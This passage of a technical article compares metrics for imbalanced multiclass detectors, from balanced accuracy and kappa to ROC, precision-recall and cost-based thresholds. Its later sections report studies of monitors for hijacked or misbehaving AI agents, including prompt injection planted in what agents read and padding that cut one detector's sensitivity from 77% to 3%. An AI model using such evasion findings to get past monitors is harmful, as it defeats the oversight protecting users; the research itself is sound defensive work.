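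Accuracy has the distance property but lacks a constant baseline, while the reverse is true of balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation. With two classes, the Matthews correlation has every property on the list except distance, but with three or more, both it and kappa lose monotonicity. Suppose three classes have one, seven and one cases, and a classifier gets both single cases right but gives six of the seven the label of the first class. Its Matthews correlation is 0.40. If it gives the seventh that label too, the correlation rises to 0.41, even though the classifier now gets every case in the largest class wrong.

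For multiclass problems, Gösgens and colleagues therefore recommend a score they call symmetric balanced accuracy, the average of macro-averaged sensitivity and macro-averaged precision. For any number of classes, it has every property except distance. If undefined precisions count as zero, Detector 1 scores 0.35 and Detector 2 scores 0.65.

Whether symmetric balanced accuracy is the right choice depends on which properties a score should have. Opitz's list includes prevalence invariance, which means that a score should not change when a class merely becomes more or less common. Symmetric balanced accuracy contains precision, so it changes with prevalence. Ordinary balanced accuracy is the best choice by Opitz's list because it satisfies all five properties. It fails the symmetry that Gösgens and colleagues ask for, but a detector's labels and the true classes have different roles, and Gösgens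 and colleagues acknowledge that some applications have reason to treat them differently.

The choice of score can change how classifiers rank. Gösgens and colleagues compared six versions of a rain forecast that differed only in the probability threshold for predicting rain. Accuracy and balanced accuracy gave different rankings in 96.5% of the comparisons, because accuracy was higher for the versions that predicted rain less often. Kappa and F1 gave different rankings in only 3.3%. In a test of seven programs that sort film reviews into five unequal classes, one program ranked fifth by accuracy and symmetric balanced accuracy, but second by balanced accuracy, macro F1 and kappa.

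### Beating chance with more than two classes

With two classes, a model beats chance if its sensitivities for the two classes add up to more than 100%, regardless of prevalence. Balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation all identify the same models as better than chance. Foulle (2025), in *Mathematical Characterization of Better-than-Random Multiclass Models*, shows that with three or more classes, the results from these metrics can differ.

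A natural test is whether each label goes to a larger share of its own class than of the remaining cases. When there are more than two classes, the remaining cases are a mixture of classes, so the result depends on how common each one is. In one of Foulle's examples, each of three classes has five cases. The model gives the first label to two cases in the first class, three in the second and none in the third. That is 40% of the first class and 30% of the rest, so the label seems informative. If the second class becomes three times as common, the label goes to 45% of the rest and the same model fails the test.

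Foulle's definition removes the dependence by comparing the classes one at a time. A model beats chance if, for every label j, no other class receives that label more often than class j does, and in at least one comparison class j receives it strictly more often. Three classes need six comparisons and four need twelve. A model fails if it sometimes uses a label but never for a case that belongs to it, however well it does on the other labels. In a balanced example from Foulle, a model fails for this reason even though it gets five of nine cases correct, where guessing would average three. Exactly 90% of all possible three-class models fail, compared with 50% of two-class models. Swapping the labels of a failing two-class model makes it beat chance, but rearranging the labels of a failing three-class model often does not help.

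Detector 2 passes all twelve comparisons, but Detector 1 fails two. Detector 1 labels 99.9% of benign cases benign, but it also labels 100% of type B and type C cases benign, so it is slightly more likely to apply the label to those events than to benign cases. The difference is only ten benign cases in 9,500, and with 200 events of types B and C it could easily be chance. Detector 1 still has a balanced accuracy above 0.25 and a kappa above zero. Foulle proves that a model that passes every comparison always has balanced accuracy above 1/K and positive kappa and Matthews correlation, but a model with those scores can still fail some comparisons.

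A classifier can pass this test without being useful. The heartbeat network passes because it gave the fusion label to five of 388 fusion beats (1.3%) and to a smaller fraction of every other class.

### The price of equal weights

Balanced accuracy gives each class a quarter of the total weight in the four-class example, so one type C case counts as much as 190 benign ones. This would suit a team that considers a missed type C event 190 times as serious as a false alarm, but the ratio results from the composition of the test set rather than a deliberate choice.

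The same weights make balanced accuracy less sensitive to false alarms than macro F1 or kappa. If Detector 2 raised 1,200 false alarms instead of 600, in the same proportions, its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.793 to 0.777, while its macro F1 would fall from 0.587 to 0.477 and its kappa from 0.506 to 0.345.

Those two scores notice false alarms because they depend on prevalence, which creates the opposite problem. Suppose the 500 events stay the same but the test set has ten or a hundred times as many benign cases, and each detector treats every class exactly as before:

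| Score | Detector 1, original | Detector 2, original | Detector 1, 10 times | Detector 2, 10 times | Detector 1, 100 times | Detector 2, 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.275 | 0.793 | 0.275 | 0.793 | 0.275 | 0.793 |
| Macro F1 | 0.288 | 0.587 | 0.284 | 0.316 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
| Prevalence-weighted F1 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.967 |
| Kappa | 0.106 | 0.506 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
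| Matthews correlation | 0.205 | 0.543 | 0.116 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.071 |

With ten times as many benign cases, Detector 2's kappa and Matthews correlation are about the same as Detector 1's on the original data. A reader comparing these scores across papers would mistake a good detector for a collapsed one. With a hundred times as many benign cases, Detector 1 scores higher than Detector 2 on both macro F1 and kappa, although it still finds far fewer events.

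That preference is defensible, because Detector 2 would by then be raising 60,000 false alarms to Detector 1's 1,000, and a small team of investigators might have no use for Detector 2. But the point at which the scores start to rank Detector 1 higher depends on their formulas, not on how many alarms the team can investigate.

Opitz suggests making any of these scores comparable across data sets by rescaling the confusion matrix so that all classes have equal size before calculating the score. Accuracy then becomes balanced accuracy, and kappa becomes (balanced accuracy − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale. Both rescaled scores are therefore as insensitive to false alarms as balanced accuracy is. Users can't work out from a score that ignores prevalence how many alarms will be false where they use the detector, but a score that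 accounts for prevalence doesn't apply where prevalence is different.

The score of a classifier that guesses without information can also change with how common the positive class is. In the simulations of *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), F1 fell steeply as the positive class became rarer, even for random guesses, while the kappa of random guesses stayed at about zero. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) collected test sets used to compare anomaly detectors. Anomalies make up 0.19% of one set and 90% of another, so a rule that calls everything an anomaly has an F1 of 0.004 on the first and 0.95 on the second. Hermary and colleagues still consider F1 and the Matthews correlation usable if readers take the anomaly rate into account when interpreting each value. Both scores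 varied little across repeated random predictions, so a high value was unlikely to arise by chance.

### Scores for very rare events

The choice of score also affects the detector itself when developers tune a model to maximise that score. Holzmann and Klar worked out the best possible classifier under each score for problems with two classes. For most common scores, this classifier flags a case if its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. The scores differ in how that threshold changes as events become rarer.

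For accuracy it equals the prevalence ratio, as the Bayes rule requires. For F1 and kappa it grows more slowly but still without limit. For the Matthews correlation it levels off, in their examples with normal distributions, though often at a very high value. For balanced accuracy it is always 1. If the classes are normal with means two standard deviations apart, Holzmann and Klar's thresholds for F1 and the formula for sensitivity given earlier lead to these sensitivities:

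| Prevalence of the event | Fewest errors | Highest F1 | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 62% | 84% |
| 1% | 10% | 32% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 5% | 84% |

Replacing accuracy with F1 thus delays the loss of the rare class but doesn't prevent it. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the classifier with the highest balanced accuracy (last column) raises about 1,900 false alarms for every event it finds, compared with about 25 for the classifier with the highest F1. Holzmann and Klar also consider a threshold that never adapts to imbalance undesirable.

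One proposed compromise adds a constant d to one of the terms in the denominator of the Matthews correlation. With d = 0 the score is the ordinary correlation, and as d grows it approaches Peirce's measure. The optimal threshold cannot exceed 1 + 1/(2d), which is 6 for d = 0.1. On 100,000 simulated cases, when the threshold was tuned for the ordinary correlation, sensitivity fell from 77% when events made up 30% of the cases to 32% when they made up 1%. With d = 0.1, it fell from 81% to 70%. Users still have to choose d, which amounts to deciding how many false alarms to accept for detecting an event.

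Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, reached a similar diagnosis with simulated events as rare as one in a million. Tuning by F1, the Matthews correlation or accuracy pushed the alarm threshold towards one of its extremes, where a system always or never raises an alarm. Nikolopoulos proposes the score

sensitivity / (α × false positive rate + 1 − α),

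where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses an institution's tolerance for false alarms. Prevalence does not appear in it. In an application to credit defaults, it led to alarms at default probabilities of 4% to 9%.

Nikolopoulos counts balanced accuracy among the unstable scores, which conflicts with Holzmann and Klar's proof. The proof is more convincing on this point, because balanced accuracy depends only on sensitivity and the false positive rate, as the proposed replacement does. The replacement is also not equitable, because a system that never raises an alarm scores 0 and one that always does scores 1, whatever the value of α.

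Both papers assume that falling sensitivity is a fault. But if a missed event does the same harm however rare it is, the threshold should rise as events become rarer, as it did under the Bayes rule. Nikolopoulos argues that in fields such as bank supervision, the harm from a miss grows as events become rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/prevalence. A fixed likelihood threshold is optimal under that assumption, but where the assumption does not hold, the stability of the score is no advantage.

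For weather forecasts, Hogan and colleagues cite a proof that almost all scores, including every linear one, tend to zero or some other constant as an event becomes rarer. This applies to Peirce's measure, which is linear, even though balanced accuracy stayed constant in the tables above. It stayed constant there because adding benign cases made the events rarer without changing the events themselves. In forecasting, an event usually becomes rarer because its definition becomes stricter, for example 50 millimetres of rain in a day instead of 10, and the stricter event is harder to predict. Sensitivity then declines, and no way of averaging over the classes can prevent that.

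## False alarms when events are rare

Sensitivity does not account for the time people spend checking false alarms. If a team investigates every case that Detector 2 labels as an event of any type, it finds 422 of the 500 events (84.4% sensitivity) but also checks 600 of the 9,500 benign cases (a 6.3% false positive rate). Only 41% of the 1,022 alarms are real. If events made up 0.25% of cases instead of 5%, only about 3% of the alarms would be real, even with the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

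### Precision from two rates and a prevalence

Let π be the prevalence of events, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Of N cases, πN are events, and the detector flags sπN of them. The other (1 − π)N cases are not events, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives

precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

The same relation is easier to use as a ratio:

true alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × (s / f).

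The odds that an alarm is real equal the number of events per non-event multiplied by the alarm's likelihood ratio, which is 57 for Detector 1 and 13.4 for Detector 2. Once non-events outnumber events by more than a detector's likelihood ratio, most of its alarms are false.

| Prevalence of events | Precision, Detector 1 | Precision, Detector 2 | Events flagged by Detector 2, per 10,000 cases | False alarms from Detector 2, per 10,000 cases |
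|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.3% | 93.0% | 4,220 | 316 |
| 5% | 75.0% | 41.3% | 422 | 600 |
| 1% | 36.5% | 11.9% | 84 | 625 |
| 0.25% | 12.5% | 3.2% | 21 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.3% | 8 | 631 |

In the lower rows, the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly every case is a non-event. At such low prevalence, better sensitivity barely improves precision. At a prevalence of 0.25%, a detector that found every event but kept Detector 2's false positive rate would have a precision of 3.8%. For half the alarms to be real at Detector 2's sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.21%, a thirtieth of its current value.

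### When the two rates carry over

A developer can use the formula to predict precision at a prevalence different from the test set's. The prediction assumes that s and f stay the same. But sensitivity can fall when a class gains new kinds of case, as it did in the 1999 intrusion-detection contest, and the false positive rate can change with the mix of non-events.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to check such a prediction against real outcomes. Their detector looks for economic announcements in the price of a stock-index future, by flagging moments when the price moves sharply within two minutes. Someone had run it on three sets of candidate times, and official records show which of the flagged times had a real announcement:

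| Candidate times | Share with a real announcement | Flagged | Real among the flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank's meeting calendar (140) | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month (200) | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (1,569) | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

Anyone who had validated the detector on the first two sets would have expected a precision of about 95% on the third. The measured precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula gives with the sensitivity for each set and a theoretical false positive rate of 36.1%. The first set could not have revealed the problem, because every candidate time in it had an announcement, so a rule that flagged everything would also have had a precision of 100% there.

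The false positive rate was so high because the threshold was based on the wrong time scale. The detector flagged two-minute moves larger than ten times the standard deviation of one-second moves. A price that wanders at random typically moves about 11 times as far in 120 seconds as in one, so more than a third of ordinary two-minute moves exceed that threshold. In a simulation with events at 2% of time points, this detector had a precision of 5.3%. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations of two-minute moves increased precision to 88.2%.

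False positive rates can also differ greatly among kinds of non-event. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. One of the detectors they trained is a logistic regression that uses which tools the agent called and simple features such as session length. It flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions, 11.8% of ordinary harmless ones and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 11.7% when all the harmless sessions are ordinary, 3.9% when all are hard negatives, and 7.6% with the test set's mix, in which 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives.

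Both rates came from AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions. On recorded sessions from another collection, AgentDojo, the same detector flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate had barely changed, but its alarms no longer carried any information, and its precision would equal the prevalence. Attackers can also change the cases deliberately. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in AgentDrift, the detector's sensitivity fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. (They did not test whether the padded attacks would still have fooled the agent.)

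### ROC and precision-recall curves

Most detectors score each case and flag the cases that score above a threshold. Each threshold gives a different sensitivity and false positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. A precision-recall curve covers the same thresholds but plots precision against sensitivity.

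The two normal distributions used earlier, with means two standard deviations apart, give these points:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 5% prevalence | Precision at 0.25% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 21.8% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 53.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.13% | 86.1% | 22.8% |

The ROC curve uses only the second and third columns, so it is the same at both prevalences. The precision-recall curve drops as events become rarer.

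The area under each curve summarises it in one number. The ROC area is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random scores, whatever the prevalence. The precision-recall area, usually estimated by average precision, is the mean precision over all levels of sensitivity. It is also 1 for a perfect detector, but for random scores it equals the prevalence. In the example above, the ROC area is 0.92 at both prevalences, while the precision-recall area is about 0.54 at 5% and 0.12 at 0.25%.

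Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that known points can be joined by a straight line on a ROC plot but not on a precision-recall plot. Detector 2 has a sensitivity of 84.4% and a precision of 41.3%. Flagging every case gives a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 5%. Tossing a coin for each case to choose between these two policies would give a sensitivity of 92.2%. At that sensitivity, a straight line between the two precision-recall points gives a precision of 23%, but the true precision is 8%.

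With several classes, the usual approach is to treat each class in turn as the event and all the others as non-events, draw a curve for each, and average the areas under the curves. For a rare class, the ROC area mostly reflects how well the detector separates that class from the majority. Suppose a detector ranks all 500 events in the test set above every benign case but cannot tell types A, B and C apart. Its ROC area for type C is 0.98, because 9,500 of the 9,950 cases that are not type C are benign. Its precision-recall area for type C is only about 0.10, because 50 of the 500 top-ranked cases are type C.

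An average of precision-recall areas across classes is hard to interpret because random scores give a different area for each class. In the four-class test set, these areas range from 0.005 for type C to 0.95 for benign, so a high area for the benign class means very little. One alternative is to average the ROC areas for every pair of classes, which removes the dependence on prevalence. If the team only needs to know whether to raise an alarm, it can add the probabilities of the three event types and draw a single curve.

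### The dispute over imbalanced data

Many researchers recommend precision-recall curves when events are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued for them by testing simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. One classifier found half the positives at a false positive rate of 16%, which produced 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its precision fell from about 76% to 24%, but its ROC curve was the same in both.

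They also constructed two classifiers that both have an ROC area of 0.8 but perform very differently on the highest-scoring cases. Their score distributions imply that at a false positive rate of 1%, the first classifier finds 4% of the positives and the second finds 32%. The second has the higher precision-recall area, and most people would prefer it if they could check only the highest-scoring cases.

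The choice of curve can reverse a comparison on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search a worm's genome for the genes of microRNAs, a class of small regulatory molecules. The data contained 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had the larger precision-recall area, 0.106 compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro.

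Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that none of this is a fault in the ROC curve. They trace the recommendation to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can be too optimistic when classes are very uneven. Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers of different skill on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Each classifier's median ROC area stayed constant and the three kept their order, so imbalance had not inflated the ROC areas. The precision-recall areas changed drastically with the share of positives. Subtracting the value for random scores, or dividing by it, did not make them comparable, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

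They suggest a partial ROC area, which covers only low false positive rates, for users who care about the top of the ranking. Up to a false positive rate of 10%, Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers have average sensitivities of 18% and 45%, so the partial area separates them clearly. The partial area also does not depend on prevalence.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to the precision-recall area on other grounds. They show that both areas can be calculated by using the score of each event as a threshold:

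ROC area = 1 − average of f(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f(t) / q(t)

Here f(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, q(t) is the fraction of all cases that score above t, and the averages are over the events. Because q(t) is small when t is high, errors near the top of the ranking carry more weight.

A ranking of ten cases shows how ROC area and average precision differ. The only two events are in second and tenth place, so the ROC area is 0.4375 and the average precision is 0.35. Swapping the first two cases, or the last two, moves an event above one more non-event and raises the ROC area by 0.0625. Swapping the first two raises average precision by 0.25, but swapping the last two raises it by only 0.011.

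This weighting can favour groups in which events are common, because their members tend to have higher scores. McDermott and colleagues prove this for the limiting case in which events in one group become extremely rare and the model's probabilities for that group are accurate. In a simulation, they gave two groups event rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the best of 15 small random changes to the ranking. Choosing by ROC area improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing by precision-recall area improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. Each group had only 100 cases in this version, so the 1% group had about one event per data set, although the researchers repeated the experiment on 20 data sets.

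They also trained models on four public data sets and compared groups by sex and race. Where the groups had very different event rates, a higher precision-recall area went with a larger advantage for the group with more events. Where the rates were similar, the results were mixed. By the same reasoning, developers who pool several event types and tune for the precision-recall area may gain most from the types that already score highly and neglect those the detector barely detects.

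The two sides agree on the arithmetic. A precision-recall curve describes a detector's alarms at one prevalence, while an ROC curve describes how well it separates the classes at any prevalence. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the use. If missed events are the more serious error, they argue, a metric should give extra weight to events with low scores, however imbalanced the data. If false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, it makes sense to give extra weight to the top of the ranking. They prefer the area under the ROC curve for comparing models whose use is not yet known.

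Many researchers report both ROC area and average precision. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, built a detector for a rare pattern in heart recordings that can signal a risk of dangerous rhythms. On a test set with 14 positives among 6,713 recordings, the detector had an ROC area of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.595. It looks nearly perfect by ROC area and mediocre by average precision, but random scores would have an average precision of only 0.002. Altman chose models by average precision because screening depends on the recordings ranked highest, but warns against comparing average precision across collections with different prevalences.

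Such comparisons are possible if the ROC points are available. Abbasi and colleagues use a method from Siblini and others that recalculates precision at every threshold for a chosen prevalence and then takes the average. This avoids the problem Richardson and colleagues found, because it adjusts each point on the curve instead of the final area under it.

### Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate

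The area under the ROC curve averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. If a team receives 10,000 cases a day and can check only 100 alarms, the false positive rate must stay below about 1%, and the rest of the curve is irrelevant. A more direct measure is the detector's highest sensitivity within that limit. For the two normal distributions above, with an ROC area of 0.92, this sensitivity is 37% at a false positive rate of 1% and 14% at 0.1%.

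The two measures can rank detectors differently. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had AI agents imitate real people who had answered three surveys before 2020. They compared the best existing detectors of AI-written text with a new one, which combines cues from all of a respondent's answers, such as how much their lengths vary. Averaged over the surveys, the new detector did better by either measure. On one survey it had the higher ROC area but found fewer of the AI respondents at every limit:

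| Results on one survey | Best existing detectors | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.613 | 0.687 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity at 5% | 15.3% | 10.5% |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 23.0% | 19.5% |

At the 1% limit, the new detector found a smaller share of AI respondents than it falsely accused of human ones.

Some detectors cannot meet a strict limit on the false positive rate because too many non-events share the highest possible score. If 2% of non-events receive that score, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 2%, so none of them can meet a limit of 1%. The team could meet the limit by checking a random half of the top-scoring cases, but this would also halve the sensitivity and leave precision unchanged.

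*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors, which are AI systems that read an agent's conversations and look for misuse. Its roughly 6,200 synthetic conversations cover decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, and injection attacks, in which a harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads. The monitors rated messages from 1 to 10 and flagged a conversation if any rating reached the threshold. The paper measures sensitivity at a false positive rate of at most 10%. It avoids F1 because F1 depends on prevalence, and misuse is far rarer in the real world than in a benchmark.

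| What the monitor reads and judges | ROC area, decomposition | Sensitivity, decomposition | ROC area, injection | Sensitivity, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, judging the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable setting |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |

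On injection attacks, the second monitor flagged at least 63% of the harmless conversations at every threshold. In this part of the benchmark, the harmless conversations also contain the planted instruction, but the agent refuses to follow it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction itself will therefore give high ratings to both harmful and harmless conversations.

A 10% limit on the false alarm rate is also generous. If 1% of conversations were injection attacks and the third monitor reached that limit, only about 9% of the conversations it flagged would be attacks. The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless conversations. In another test, the agent refused a decomposition attack at the first harmful step, but monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations with most of the underlying models.

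### Alarms from AI safety detectors in 2026

Test sets for detectors of hijacked or misbehaving agents usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real use would. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of these detectors. In test sets that mixed normal cases with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share.

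In their own tests, they set thresholds for the trained detectors so as to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions that has a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. The last two columns below follow from the formula for precision:

| Detector | Test data | ROC area | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 2% |
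|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent neural network | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 84% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 96% | 32.0% |

At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct one. The two versions of AlignmentCheck have almost the same ROC area, but the Claude version has more than three times the precision at that attack rate, because its built-in rule for raising an alarm has a much lower false positive rate. That advantage did not carry over to AgentDrift, where the Claude version flagged 31.3% of the harmless sessions and had a precision of 5.4% at the same attack rate. Its precision on AgentDojo is also uncertain,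 with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%, because there were only 392 harmless sessions.

A detector that read the full text of each session raised no false alarms on AgentDrift and had an ROC area of 0.999. Abbasi and colleagues attribute these results to the way the data were made, with a separate template for each category of session. On AgentDojo, the detector's ROC area was 0.520, about the same as guessing.

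*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a monitor must predict misconduct before it happens. The benchmark has 1,000 short sequences of actions, in pairs that share the same task. One sequence in each pair leads to an unethical act, and the monitor sees only the steps before it. The researchers then calculated precision at a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests among those that people send to chatbots. They called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of the unethical sequences and had a precision of at least 70%. None of the models met both limits:

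| Model | Unethical sequences missed | Precision at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% |

Gemma3-27B had the highest F1 on the balanced data, apart from the model that generated the sequences, but if 8% of sequences were unethical, about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct missed the first limit by less than two percentage points, but its precision depends heavily on the assumed prevalence. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.8%, so if only 1% of sequences were unethical, about half its alarms would be false.

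Two detectors with the same error rate can differ greatly in how many of their alarms are false. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors of AI-generated images on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. A single detector and a system that combined the scores of several detectors each made 106 errors, an accuracy of 94.7%. The single detector missed 99 generated faces and wrongly flagged 7 real ones, while the combined system missed 40 and wrongly flagged 66. If only 1% of images were generated, 57% of the images flagged by the single detector would be generated, compared with 13% of those flagged by the combined system.

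These figures may not hold for other images. The real and generated faces had different compression settings, and the detectors may have picked up that difference instead of signs that a face was generated. On 80 screenshots from another collection, neither detector did measurably better than chance.

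## Changing the decision rule with costs and thresholds

A model can give useful probabilities and still find no events if the threshold for turning those probabilities into labels is too high. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regressions on simulated data in which 1% of cases were events. When they flagged only cases with a predicted probability above 50%, the median sensitivity was 0%. Lowering the threshold to 1% gave the same models a much better balance between events found and false alarms.

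They saw the same effect in data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. At a threshold of 50%, a model found 31% of the malignant tumours in the test set and raised false alarms on 4% of the benign ones. At a threshold of 19%, which was the share of malignant tumours in the training data, it found about 70% of the malignant tumours and raised false alarms on about a quarter of the benign ones.

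### The label with the lowest expected cost

A threshold should reflect how bad each kind of error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule. Let C(k, j) be the cost of giving label j to a case that truly belongs to class k. The expected cost of label j for a case with input x is

Σₖ P(k | x) C(k, j),

and the best label is the one with the lowest expected cost. If every error costs 1 and correct labels cost nothing, the sum equals 1 − P(j | x), so the rule chooses the most probable class and makes the fewest errors.

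With two classes, let p be the probability that the case is an event, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not flagging it has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper if

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a case is a 1/21 probability, or about 4.8%, that it belongs to the rare class. The likelihood ratio then only has to exceed the ratio of common to rare cases divided by 20, so this weighting cancels out an imbalance of 20 to 1.

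The rule also helps when the probability of an event is split among several types. In the earlier case, the probabilities were 40% for benign and 25% for type A, the most likely of the three event types. Suppose that false alarms and mix-ups between event types cost 1 each, and that labelling an event benign costs M. The expected cost is then 0.6M for the label benign and 0.75 for the label A, so A is the better label once M exceeds 1.25.

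The same costs can rescue the event labels of Detector 2, which the observer who saw nothing else replaced with "benign" to make the fewest errors. The confusion matrix gives the probabilities behind this result, and the miss cost at which each label becomes worth keeping:

| Detector 2's label | Chance that the case is an event | Chance that the label is right | Worth keeping if a miss costs more than |
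|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45.8% | 43.4% | 1.24 |
| B | 38.3% | 34.0% | 1.73 |
| C | 31.0% | 24.1% | 2.44 |

With a miss cost of 1, the observer gives every case the same label. Raising the cost to 20, with the same probabilities, makes it use all three labels and flag 422 of the 500 events.

### Which detector is cheaper

Costs also let us choose between the two detectors, which we could not do using the error rate. Detector 1 raises 10 false alarms and labels 470 events benign, so its total cost is 10 + 470M. Detector 2 raises 600 false alarms, mixes up 37 events and labels 78 benign, so its total cost is 637 + 78M. The totals are equal at M = 627/392, or about 1.6. Detector 1 has the lower cost below that value, and Detector 2 has the lower cost above it.

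| Cost of a miss | Always benign | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 480 | 715 |
| 1.6 | 800 | 762 | 762 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2,360 | 1,027 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 9,410 | 2,197 |

Few teams searching for rare events would consider a miss less than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, so Detector 2 is usually the better choice at this prevalence. But the break-even point depends on prevalence. If events made up 0.25% of cases instead of 5%, and each detector's error rate within each class stayed the same, Detector 2 would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

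In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) recommend plotting a classifier's expected cost over the full range of costs and class proportions, because a single score cannot show where one classifier becomes better than another. The plot also shows where giving every case the same label would have a lower expected cost than using the classifier. In the test set of 10,000 cases, Detector 2 is worth using when one miss is as bad as about 1.5 to 116 false alarms. Below that range, labeling everything benign has a lower expected cost, and above it, labeling everything type A does.

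The costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises the cost matrix published with a well-known set of German loan applications. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The matrix should count the profit of 1 as a gain from lending, not as a cost of refusal. The mistake changes the totals but not the decisions, since with either version the bank refuses a loan when the chance of default exceeds one in six.

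Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 3.8%.

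### Rules that adjust for prevalence

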